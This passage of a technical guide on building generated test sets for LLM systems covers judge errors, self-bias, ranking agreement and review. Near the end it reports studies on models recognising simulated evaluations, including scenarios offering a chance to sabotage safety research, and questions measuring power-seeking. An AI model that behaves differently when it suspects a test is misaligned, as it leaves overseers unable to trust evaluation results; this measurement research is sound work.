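| GPT-4o | science | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | general knowledge | 3.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | science | 3.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | general knowledge | 26.6% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | science | 59.2% | 97.3% |

When the expected output was wrong, none of the three models grading replies reliably passed the right reply and failed the wrong one. GPT-5 graded almost entirely by whether a reply matched the expected output, so it would carry the error into the score. GPT-4o often rejected the wrong reply because it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, but it also rejected the right reply for not matching the expected output. Qwen-2.5-72B frequently accepted both.

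If the judge passes a share $u$ of the truly right replies and a share $v$ of the wrong replies that match the expected output, the faulty cases contribute $e(ub+vm)$ to the score instead of $em$. With GPT-4o's rates for general knowledge and perfect grading of the sound cases, System X would score 83.8% and System Y, the worse system, would still score higher at 86.1%, though its lead would be about half as large as before. With GPT-5 as the judge, the scores would be 84.0% and 88.0%, almost the same as with exact match.

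A judge is even less likely to depart from a wrong reference if it makes the same mistake as the generator. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the reference, its accuracy in following the reference hardly fell. The judges also followed wrong references more closely when the references named obscure people or the question was about a fast-changing fact.

The conflict also matters when the expected output is right but surprising. If a law changed after the judge's training, or a shop has an unusually generous policy, a judge like GPT-4o may fail a correct reply because the stored answer conflicts with what the model learned in training. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points with random replacements, and from 13.0 to 11.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason first helped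 with plausible replacements but made it slightly worse with random ones. A stricter instruction therefore helps when a surprising expected output is correct, but it also makes the judge more likely to grade by a wrong one.

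## Does a generated test favour the model that wrote it?

Models often score better on tests they generated than their ability warrants, which researchers call self-bias. The size of the effect varies widely. In a 2025 experiment, seven models scored on average about 10% above the group's average on maths tests they had written. Most measurements from 2026 show a much smaller average effect, but a few models still gained a lot.

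Self-bias matters most when a developer compares models. If Claude writes the test cases for a shop's refund assistant, a version that runs on Claude may score higher than one that runs on GPT just because Claude wrote the cases.

### How to measure it

A high score on a model's own test may only mean that the test is easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They then compared the result with the same ratio on a benchmark made by people:

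$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{model's score, generated test}}{\text{group average, generated test}} - \frac{\text{model's score, human-made test}}{\text{group average, human-made test}}$$

Suppose a model scores 66% on the human-made test, where the average is 60%, and 84% on its own test, where the average is 70%. Dividing each score by the average gives 1.1 and 1.2, and the model's self-bias is the difference, 0.1.

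The team generated the tests with BenchMaker, a program most of them had also worked on. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a maths test and a language-understanding test, and all seven took every test. The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average score of 60%, these equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

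Some of the models had probably seen the human-made benchmarks in training. Yuan and colleagues found statistical signs of this for two models in maths and four in language understanding. Such a model scores too high on the human-made test, which makes its self-bias look smaller and the other models' self-bias look larger. This does not affect the two averages. The same seven models also served as the reference group, so their ratios on any test average exactly 1, and the human-made benchmark cancels out.

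### Wrong answers, subjects and style

A model could score well on a test it wrote because the expected answers contain the same mistakes it makes when taking the test, because the questions cover subjects it is good at, or because their wording is easy for it to interpret. Yuan and colleagues estimated each effect by using the model to generate only one part of the test.

| Possible cause | Questions | Expected outputs | Bias in maths | Bias in language |
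|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected outputs | written by people | from the model | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | from the model, reworded by o3-mini | from o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | written by people, reworded by the model | from people | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong expected outputs made up 67% of the sum of the three effects in maths and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are not exact shares of the self-bias, because the three effects add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in maths).

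This fits the arithmetic of shared errors, since a model that stored a wrong expected output will often make the same mistake when it takes the test. Models don't always give the same answer twice, but on average they still agree with themselves more than with one another. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If $E_1$ is the average chance that a model matches its own stored answer, and $E_2$ is the chance when the writer and the test taker are each picked at random from $T$ models, then

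$$E_1 - E_2 = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y \big(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\big)^2 \ge 0$$

For example, suppose one model answers "2 April" 90% of the time and "1 April" otherwise, while another answers "2 April" only 30% of the time and "1 April" otherwise. Two answers from the first model match 82% of the time, two from the second match 58% of the time, and one from each match 34% of the time. Models match their own answers at least as often as each other's only on average. A steadier model can match the answers of a model whose answers vary a lot more often than that model matches them itself.

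The 67% and 80% are less certain than they look. Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to reword and answer the questions because having people do it for every combination was impractical. Any mistakes o3-mini shares with some of the models would distort the estimate for subject. The researchers also measured the effect of wrong answers on questions written by people. If those questions are harder than the ones the models write, the models make more mistakes on them, and the estimate of that effect is too high. On the generated maths tests, o3-mini marked about 12% of the expected outputs as wrong.

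### Spreading the work over several models

*SILENCER* is also the name of the remedy, which uses several generators together:

1. Each model proposes topics and other attributes for the questions, and every generator draws on the combined list.
2. A randomly chosen model rewords each question.
3. All the models answer the question, and its generator compares their answers and reasoning before it settles on the expected output.
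4. The program merges the tests. It gives more weight to tests whose scores agree with the merged scores, and recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

The table shows the effect on the maths tests. The correlation is between models' scores on the generated test and their scores on MATH, the human-made benchmark. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. These runs used 16 reference models, so the starting value differs slightly from 0.103.

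| Method | Self-bias | Correlation with MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Combined topics only | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Corrected answers only | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three, tests merged equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| All three, tests merged by weight | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging. Correcting the answers reduced it only a little, even though wrong answers seemed to be its main cause. This was probably because most of the wrong answers remained. The share of answers that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

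Across three subjects and two ways of generating tests, the full method raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833 and used about 30% more tokens. The correlation is better evidence than the near-zero self-bias, which is an average, so one model's gain could cancel out another's loss.

Merging dilutes each generator's bias, so the number of generators matters more than the number of cases. With equal merging, increasing the generators from three to seven cut the self-bias from 0.031 to 0.008, while increasing the questions per topic from 50 to 200 made no difference. The weights hardly helped with only three generators (a correlation of 0.912 instead of 0.909), so a small team can skip them.

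Without the shop's refund policy, even seven generators can't supply the 30-day limit.

### When the same model writes and judges

Self-bias can also arise in tests that have no expected outputs. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich studied this in machine translation (*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, 2025). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts for every language pair. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the text scored the translations from 1 to 6 without a reference translation.

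The researchers turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best. If $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the test that model $o$ wrote and scored, and $|M|$ is the number of models, then

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o\neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

A negative value means that the model ranks itself better than the other models rank it. These are the averages for translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish:

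| Translator | Rank on Gemini's test | Rank on GPT's test | Rank on Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.55 |

Each model ranked itself first, so the choice of generator would have decided the winner. When the four languages were analysed separately, the only case without self-bias was Gemini on Kurdish.

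The formula probably exaggerates how much a model overrates itself. It treats the other two models' rankings as correct, but each of those models also favours itself and so ranks its competitors lower.

Xu and colleagues also tested writing and judging separately. They isolated the writing by scoring the translations with MetricX, a separate program, and isolated the judging by using texts written by people.

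| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

They conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models showed significantly more self-bias when they both wrote the test and judged the outputs than when they only wrote the test. But Gemini and GPT showed even more when they only judged. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but judging seems to be the larger problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in rubric-based scoring, judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them.

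Part of the writing bias comes from asking a model for a text and its reference translation together. Xu and colleagues found that models then wrote texts that were easier to translate than when asked for the text alone. For Gemini in Bemba, the MetricX error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, but for Claude only from 4.07 to 3.89. A generator that writes a question and its expected output in one response may likewise avoid questions it can't answer. However, asking for the text alone did not remove the self-bias.

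The models also had habits that helped when they translated their own texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the same word dozens of times, then translated the passage into a normal English sentence. When translating these Gemini texts, Gemini removed the repetition somewhat more often than the other two models did.

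More varied texts partly reduced the self-bias. From each set of 200 texts, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most like the rest of the set with the 50 least like it. When MetricX scored the outputs, the self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models scored the outputs themselves, Claude's self-bias was still −0.60 with the most varied texts, and GPT's hardly changed.

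The effect was weaker when the source texts were in a language that the models write well. For English texts translated into Bemba or Aymara, every model's self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.15. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with open-ended chatbot questions in English and Korean, except that GPT-4.1 had a self-bias of about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba. From Chinese to English, each model still gave itself the best score, but by less than 0.1 points on the six-point scale. All three translated so well that their scores barely differed.

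The choice of generator also mattered less when the tested models differed widely in quality. All three generators ranked three weaker open models in the same order. This supports using a strong model to compare weaker ones that did not help write the test.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models in the two studies. In 2026, several teams checked for self-bias while building benchmarks, and most found little on average.

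The clearest exception is *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which a generator writes two conversations and plants a flaw in one of them. An LLM judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw, and the type of flaw. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th place among 21 judges and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 stayed in nearly the same order. The second test had only 107 usable pairs, so the exact places are uncertain, but each model ranked higher on the test it had generated, which is consistent with self-bias.

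Wrong expected outputs are a less likely explanation here, because the program chose the flaw before the generator wrote the conversations. Perhaps a model finds it easier to spot flaws of the kind it would write itself. So choosing the expected answer first doesn't guarantee a neutral test.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used several model families to write tasks for AI agents. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family than on the rest, but the gap varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. GPT-5.4 mini scored 28.2 points higher on its own family's tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower on its own.

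Gaps like these can reflect difficulty instead of bias, because a model family that writes easy tasks will seem to favour itself. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight families on computer science questions, after removing faulty questions. GPT models did 2.6 points better on questions from their own family, and Claude did 9.1 points worse. Claude and Qwen, the only families that did worse on their own questions, had written the two hardest sets.

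A model's general strength can be just as misleading. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the generators' families led the others by 5.9 points overall but had no additional advantage on the tasks that models had written, so they were probably just better models. *DevBench* (2026) adjusted statistically for the strength of each tested model and the difficulty of each generator's code problems, and found only a small, non-significant advantage for models from the same company. Its three generators, which included GPT-4o, were older models.

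A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance when there are few questions. In *SemVerBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on questions from its own model family than on those from other families, but only 60 questions came from its own family. If a model scores about 80%, the margin of error for comparing 60 questions with 120 others is about 12 points.

Taking the answers from outside the model seems to reduce a test's bias towards the model that wrote it. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests models on invented patient records. The answers come from a structured description of each patient, and a language model only writes the notes. When GPT 5.3 rewrote notes that Kimi had written, the ranking of the tested models stayed essentially the same, and GPT did slightly worse on its own version.

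Language models still show some favouritism as judges, too. A GPT judge favoured creative writing by GPT models in one of two settings in *CSWBench* (2026). Leaving out its scores for those models did not change the ranking of the twelve models tested.

### Choosing a generator for a system built on the same model

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Claude, and the developer wants to know whether to switch to GPT. Each model writes half the cases, and these invented scores come back:

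| | Cases written by Claude | Cases written by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant on Claude | 84% | 74% |
| Assistant on GPT | 79% | 76% |

Claude's cases look easier, since both assistants score higher on them. But the Claude assistant scores 10 points higher on them, and the GPT assistant only 3. The 7-point difference is the two models' self-bias added together, and we can't tell from the table how much comes from each.

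Testing a third assistant, built on an unrelated model, can help separate a difference in difficulty from bias. If it also scores 3 points higher on Claude's cases, those cases are about 3 points easier, and only Claude's cases favour the model that wrote them. The GPT-written cases then give the fair comparison, which GPT wins by 2 points. Merging the two halves equally would have put Claude ahead, 79% to 77.5%, because equal merging is fair only if both models favour themselves equally.

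Few teams can measure this precisely. With 200 cases from each generator, the margin of error on the 7-point difference could be as large as 11 points. Teams can more easily avoid the problem by choosing a generator and a judge from companies with no models in the comparison. Some bias remains because models from different companies share many mistakes, so someone should check the expected outputs against the shop's policy, or a program should compute them.

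If no outside model is good enough to write the cases, the developer can record in the metadata which model wrote each one, then check each system's score with the cases written by its own model family left out. When Kamiński and colleagues did this, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed.

Using the same model to write the test and run the assistant is less of a problem when the developer is only comparing two prompts for the Claude assistant. Self-bias will probably raise both scores by a similar amount, so the difference between them is still useful. The main exception is a prompt that corrects a mistake the generator also makes, because the better assistant then loses points for correct answers. Both scores are likely to be too high, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether the assistant is ready for customers.

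## Do generated tests rank systems as hand-written tests do?

Often a developer only needs to know which of several systems is best. A generated test with inflated scores can still show this, as long as it ranks the systems in the same order as a good hand-written test would. In published comparisons, it usually does so when the systems differ widely in ability. It is much less reliable when the systems are close in ability, or when the generated questions are unlike the ones people ask.

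### Measuring agreement

Suppose a shop scores four refund assistants on two tests:

| Assistant | Hand-written test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 94% |
| B | 76% | 90% |
| C | 71% | 91% |
| D | 55% | 80% |

Kendall's tau compares the systems two at a time. Four systems make six pairs, and the tests agree on every pair except B and C:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{5-1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

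Spearman's rho uses the difference $d$ between each system's two ranks. B and C each move by one place, so with $n=4$ systems

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8$$

Both measures run from −1, when the order is reversed, to 1, when it is identical. Rho penalises large moves more heavily than tau does. If the generated test had put A last and left the others in order, tau would be 0 and rho −0.2. Some papers instead give the share of pairs in the right order, which is 83% in the original example and would be about 50% for random guessing.

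*Benchmark^2* (2026) treats an average tau above 0.7 as high agreement, 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything lower as low. These bands mean little when only four systems are ranked, because a random order reaches 0.67 or higher one time in six.

A generated test can rank systems in the same order as a hand-written test and still give them the wrong scores. If B had scored 92% on the generated test, tau and rho would both be 1. Assistant D would still look fairly good at 80%, although it fails almost half of the hand-written cases. The generated test also shrinks the gap between A and D from 27 points to 14. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, therefore measure the average error in the scores and how far apart the systems are, as well as their order.

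### Copies of public benchmarks

The most favourable result comes from *YourBench*, the tool that writes questions from documents. Its developers used it to imitate part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, by supplying a few Wikipedia pages for each of seven subjects. The new questions cost less than $15 in total. Eight open models from 2023 and 2024 answered both versions, and their average scores were in the same order on each (rho = 1).

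Luck is not a plausible explanation for the agreement, since eight models can be ranked in 40,320 ways. But part of the ranking was easy to reproduce, because almost any test of knowledge would put Llama 2 7B and Qwen1 7B at the bottom. On the generated questions they averaged 43% and 60%, while the other models scored at least 66%.

The evidence is less convincing for models with close scores. Averaging the paper's subject scores puts Qwen1 72B only 0.2 points ahead of Qwen2.5 7B on the generated questions. The paper's printed averages don't match those subject scores, and they put the two models in opposite orders on the two tests. Swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking would lower rho only to 0.976, so a correlation near 1 is weak evidence that a test can separate close competitors, which developers need when choosing between good models.

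The scores for individual subjects agreed much less. These are the ranges for the seven models other than Llama 2 7B:

| Subject | Original questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 58–93% | 61–77% |
| Social science | 80–92% | 46–52% |
| Virology | 44–56% | 55–65% |
| World religions | 70–91% | 49–58% |

The models look much weaker in virology than in social science on the original questions, but the order is reversed on the generated ones. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, rho was only 0.30. Averaging over the subjects hides this disagreement, because every model faces the same mixture of easier and harder tests.

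*YourBench* presents the lower averages as a sign that its questions are harder. Wrong expected outputs would also lower the averages, and would bring the models' scores closer together. Either harder questions or wrong expected outputs could explain why seven models scored within six points of each other in social science.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, made a broader comparison using 12 public datasets in which people had written questions about passages of text. They had language models write new questions about the same passages. Another model reworded most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, and added wrong answer options. The human questions were therefore partly model-written, though changing the model that reworded them made little difference.

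When they mixed the questions of five generators, the multiple-choice tests ranked the models much as the human questions did, with a rho of 0.91. The accuracy figures agreed less well, with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.74. The choice of generator mattered a great deal:

| Generator | Rho, multiple choice | Rho, open-ended | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models mixed | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
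| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy questions that every model scored near 100%. Rho was still a respectable 0.75, although the scores couldn't show how good any model was. The questions were probably easy because they gave too much detail. Majurski and Matuszek had asked for questions that made sense on their own, and some generators included so much information that the questions became easier to answer. One question from another generator asked only for the year in which French naval deployments had defended a fortress, but it also named the fortress, its island and the city whose approaches it guarded.

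A high rho can also arise when two tests measure different things. Majurski and Matuszek generated one test from a paper on robotic prosthetic hands and another from a paper on language-model benchmarks. The two tests' rankings of the models had a rho of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. Models that are better in general tend to be better at both subjects. So when a generated test agrees with a hand-written one, the agreement may come from the models' general ability and not from a good match between the questions. Such agreement is little help to a team comparing two assistants that run on the same model and differ only in their prompts.

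In a further experiment, Majurski and Matuszek used free textbooks to generate questions imitating six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The rank correlation (rho) between the generated and original tests was 0.83 over 13 models. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found nine faulty, the same 7.5% that Yuan and colleagues had found for BenchMaker. An error rate of that size evidently doesn't destroy the ranking when the models' scores are far apart. Majurski and Matuszek don't yet consider the method suitable for the strongest models.

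### Changing the retriever or the model

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the passages the retriever finds. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) examined whether a generated test can guide the choice of each part. The study used two public datasets and two from the software company Pega, each with about 100 human-written questions. GPT-4o wrote another 100 questions and answers for each dataset from its documents.

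They first kept the answering model fixed and compared four retrieval settings, which gave it one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum relevance. When they scored the answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, tau averaged 0.84 over the four datasets, about what it would be if two of the orders matched perfectly and the other two each had one adjacent pair swapped. The settings were not very hard to rank, because more passages generally led to better answers.

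Context precision, which rates whether the retriever puts the useful passages first, behaved differently from the other measures, with tau averaging only 0.08. The first passage was usually enough for the generated questions, so every setting scored well on them, but the setting with one passage did clearly worse on most of the human datasets. A developer relying on the generated questions could have concluded that one passage was enough.

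Van Elburg and colleagues then fixed the retrieval settings and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. This time the generated and hand-written tests often ranked the models differently, and tau was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure. The researchers offer two possible explanations.

The first is a mismatch between the tasks. Generated questions were mostly more specific and technical than the human ones. In one public dataset, a person had asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, a question whose answer depends on the year. The generated question was about which award an actor had won at a particular film festival in 2009. Real users of Pega's assistants also asked general or vague questions. Every system scored higher on the generated tests, so these tests probably also missed differences in how well the models handle vague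 questions. The other public dataset, SQuAD, had the opposite mismatch. Its human questions needed only a few words copied from the text, while the generated ones needed an explanation.

The other explanation is that style affects the scores. Models differ in the length and wording of their answers, while changing the retriever leaves the style much the same. A word-overlap score can favor a model whose style resembles that of the expected outputs. GPT-4o wrote the expected outputs and was also tested, so self-bias may have contributed. But the style of the expected outputs can't be the only cause, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that ignore the expected output.

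The study compared only four or five systems at a time and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. It also used a simple prompt and no filtering, so a better generation method might have closed some of the gap.

### When an agent builds the test

Newer models given much more time don't necessarily do better. Zhu and colleagues asked five AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line. Each agent had up to 16 hours and a target of 50 tasks. It could see seven models' scores on the real benchmarks, try out its tasks on those models, and revise the tasks and the scoring. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and three others.

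The ten substitutes put between 41% and 69% of the pairs in the right order, and half of them did worse than chance. Rho ranged from −0.19 to 0.59. Claude Opus 4.7 built the substitute that scored 69%, which was for Terminal-Bench, and that share corresponds to a tau of about 0.38.

| Agent and benchmark | Pairs in the right order | Average error in scores | Spread of scores (1 = same as original) |
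|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Terminal-Bench | 69% | 20.7 points | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 62% | 7.9 points | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 43% | 3.0 points | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SWE-bench | 41% | 18.7 points | 3.91 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest to the real scores but still put most pairs in the wrong order. This can happen when the real scores are close together, because an error of three points is then enough to change the order. The top row has the best order, but its scores are about 21 points off.

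How well a test ranked the models used to tune it was also a poor guide to how well it ranked new ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's SWE-bench substitute ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the seven models it had used for tuning, but only 14% of pairs that included at least one of the other three. A developer who keeps adjusting a generated test until it reproduces a known ranking could likewise end up with a test that ranks new models poorly.

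This was harder than imitating MMLU because the agents had to replace long coding tasks with ones that were cheap to run, while the MMLU imitation kept the multiple-choice format. The low agreement gives more reason to doubt cheap substitutes for agent tests than to doubt generated questions in general.

### Questions that users don't ask

Exam questions and questions about Wikipedia passages are not much like messages to a help desk. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated questions with questions from students who might use a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. In a survey, students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

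| | Generated | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| No single page in the collection could answer it | 0% | 49% |
| Right page in the top five, search by meaning | 85% | 55% |
| Right page in the top five, meaning and keywords combined | 90% | 53% |

A student might write only "Timetable?", while the generator asked about the administrative conditions for registering for the next semester. The generator also spread its questions over 165 sources, whereas a quarter of the students' answerable questions were about one source, the academic calendar.

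The combined search was clearly the best option on the generated questions, but it had no advantage on the students' questions, and it took 1.7 times as long as searching by meaning alone. The difference between 55% and 53% on the students' questions is only three questions out of 165, which is too small to show that the combined search is worse. Still, anyone relying on the generated test would have expected a benefit that the students would probably not have noticed.

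Real questions can also give misleading results. Returning the same five popular pages for every question would have found the right page for 54.5% of the students' answerable questions, matching the best search method, and for 23% of the generated ones. A test that copies the mix of real questions is a better measure of typical use, but spreading the questions evenly across pages shows more about how a system handles rarely visited ones.

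The comparison is limited because the generator ran with its default settings and students recalled their questions for a survey instead of typing them into the chatbot. But the size of the generated set doesn't explain the gap, since the combined search still scored about 90% on random samples of 165 generated questions.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) uses real search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia to test whether a language model should expand each query before the search. The most thorough method tested, HyDE, has the model write an imaginary answer and then looks for articles that resemble it. On 1,000 real queries, an ordinary combined search returned documents for 72.2% and HyDE for 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 percentage points. On generated queries in keyword form, the gain was 32.9 points.

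HyDE came first on both kinds of query, so the generated queries ranked these two methods correctly. But they gave the wrong size for HyDE's benefit, and a developer needs an accurate figure to decide whether the benefit justifies the extra time. In this system, HyDE raised the time per query from 37 to 96 seconds.

The paper emphasizes a larger gap, concluding that generated queries imply a need for expansion in over 90% of cases, compared with 27.8% for real ones. These two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. HyDE returned documents for 93–95% of the generated queries, so the ordinary search must already have returned documents for about 60% of the keyword ones. The difference between 32.9 and 14.2 points is a fairer measure of the gap.

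After GPT-3.5 Turbo condensed long generated queries into keywords, they were still unrealistic and used a richer vocabulary than people did. A real user might type "human anatomy", while one condensed query combined Impressionism, French painting, the 19th century and style.

The direction of the error also varies. In Warsaw, keyword matching looked more useful on generated questions than on real ones. In the encyclopedia, real users often typed the name of a topic, which keyword matching handles well. Developers therefore can't apply one standard correction to the results of generated tests.

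Generated cases aren't always easier than natural ones. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on 27 natural cases of conflicting information and 282 synthetic ones. The models recognised the conflict in 36% of the natural cases and 32% of the synthetic ones. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few natural cases, the similar rates are only rough evidence that the two kinds are equally hard. The models' average score for staying faithful to the documents was lower on the synthetic cases, at 0.68 compared with 0.83 on the natural ones.

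### When the human questions are doubtful too

Two tests of the same trait can diverge widely, as an older example shows. In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on AI risk. People wrote roughly a third of them, and language models wrote the rest. The expected output for each question is the option that reveals a tendency, such as a wish for power, rather than a right answer in the usual sense.

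When researchers re-examined the collection in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku chose the option marked as power-seeking on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. It would have seemed fairly safe on the first set and dangerous on the second. Across all 16 topics, the average difference between the two sets was 23 points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

The researchers also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted, which may explain part of the extreme result. If nobody corrected the power-seeking key before the comparison, a score of 88% would mean that Haiku chose the power-seeking option only 12% of the time.

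The researchers then used newer models to generate replacements, and the average gap fell to 2–3 points, but only when the prompt included topics extracted from the human-written questions. They left these topics out of their final version because the human questions did not cover everything they wanted to test, and the generated questions would have had the same omissions.

The human-written questions also had faults. An LLM judge gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. Such judges can favor model-written prose, so the scores don't establish that the generated questions were better, but they are a reason not to assume that the hand-written test is correct whenever the two disagree. Low agreement between the rankings shows only that at least one of the tests is a poor measure of what the developer cares about.

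### Do models recognise generated tests?

A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its users. It matters less for tests of ability, because a refund assistant that recognises a test question still has to work out the deadline.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how realistic generated scenarios look to the models being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and simulated any tool results. The tested model then saw one simulated transcript and one real conversation, and chose the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one about half the time.

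| Tested model | Simulated transcript chosen, standard method | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

In the refined version, the simulator drafted four possible next steps at each turn. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts, the simulator improved them, and the copy picked the one that looked most like real use. This helped, but it took more computation, and the scenarios drifted further from what the researchers had meant to test.

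The models may have been reacting to the subject as much as to the writing, because few real users give a model an opportunity for serious misconduct. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the effect of the subject from that of the writing. They summarised coding tasks that their own staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model simulate new sessions around them. Even the best model tested could tell the simulated session from the real one in only 62% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. When the simulated task instead gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, the models recognised the test far more easily. A generator can evidently imitate the setting quite well if the task is ordinary.

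Tests made from human material can be just as recognisable as generated ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified transcripts from a range of evaluations, including a school mathematics competition and SWE-bench. It labelled 98.9–100% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The result is therefore no evidence that generated cases are easier to spot than hand-written ones.

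Williams and colleagues at OpenAI came much closer to real use by replaying real conversations. They removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. On three measures of whether a model suspects a test, the rates for replays stayed within 2.6 times those for real conversations. A replay supplies a realistic input but no expected output, so someone still has to decide what a good reply would be.

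## How should generated cases be reviewed?

Review is most reliable when a person answers each question before seeing the expected answer, because people who see a model's answer first often adopt it. This is slow, so developers usually check a sample by hand and use models to search the rest for suspicious cases. Models catch many faults, but they tend to miss the mistakes they would make themselves.

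### Reviewing one case

Suppose a generator saw only the first page of the shop's policy and wrote this case:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | "I bought headphones two weeks ago and opened them, but they don't fit. Can I return them?" |
| Expected output | "Yes, within 30 days of purchase" |
| Evaluator | LLM judge that looks for the same answer as expected |

A careful review has seven steps:

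1. Read only the input, with the full policy to hand, and write down an answer.
2. Uncover the expected output and compare. If the two differ, go back to the policy, since the reviewer may be the one who is wrong.
3. Look for other right answers that the case would fail.
4. Check that the input contains everything the assistant needs, such as the date of purchase.
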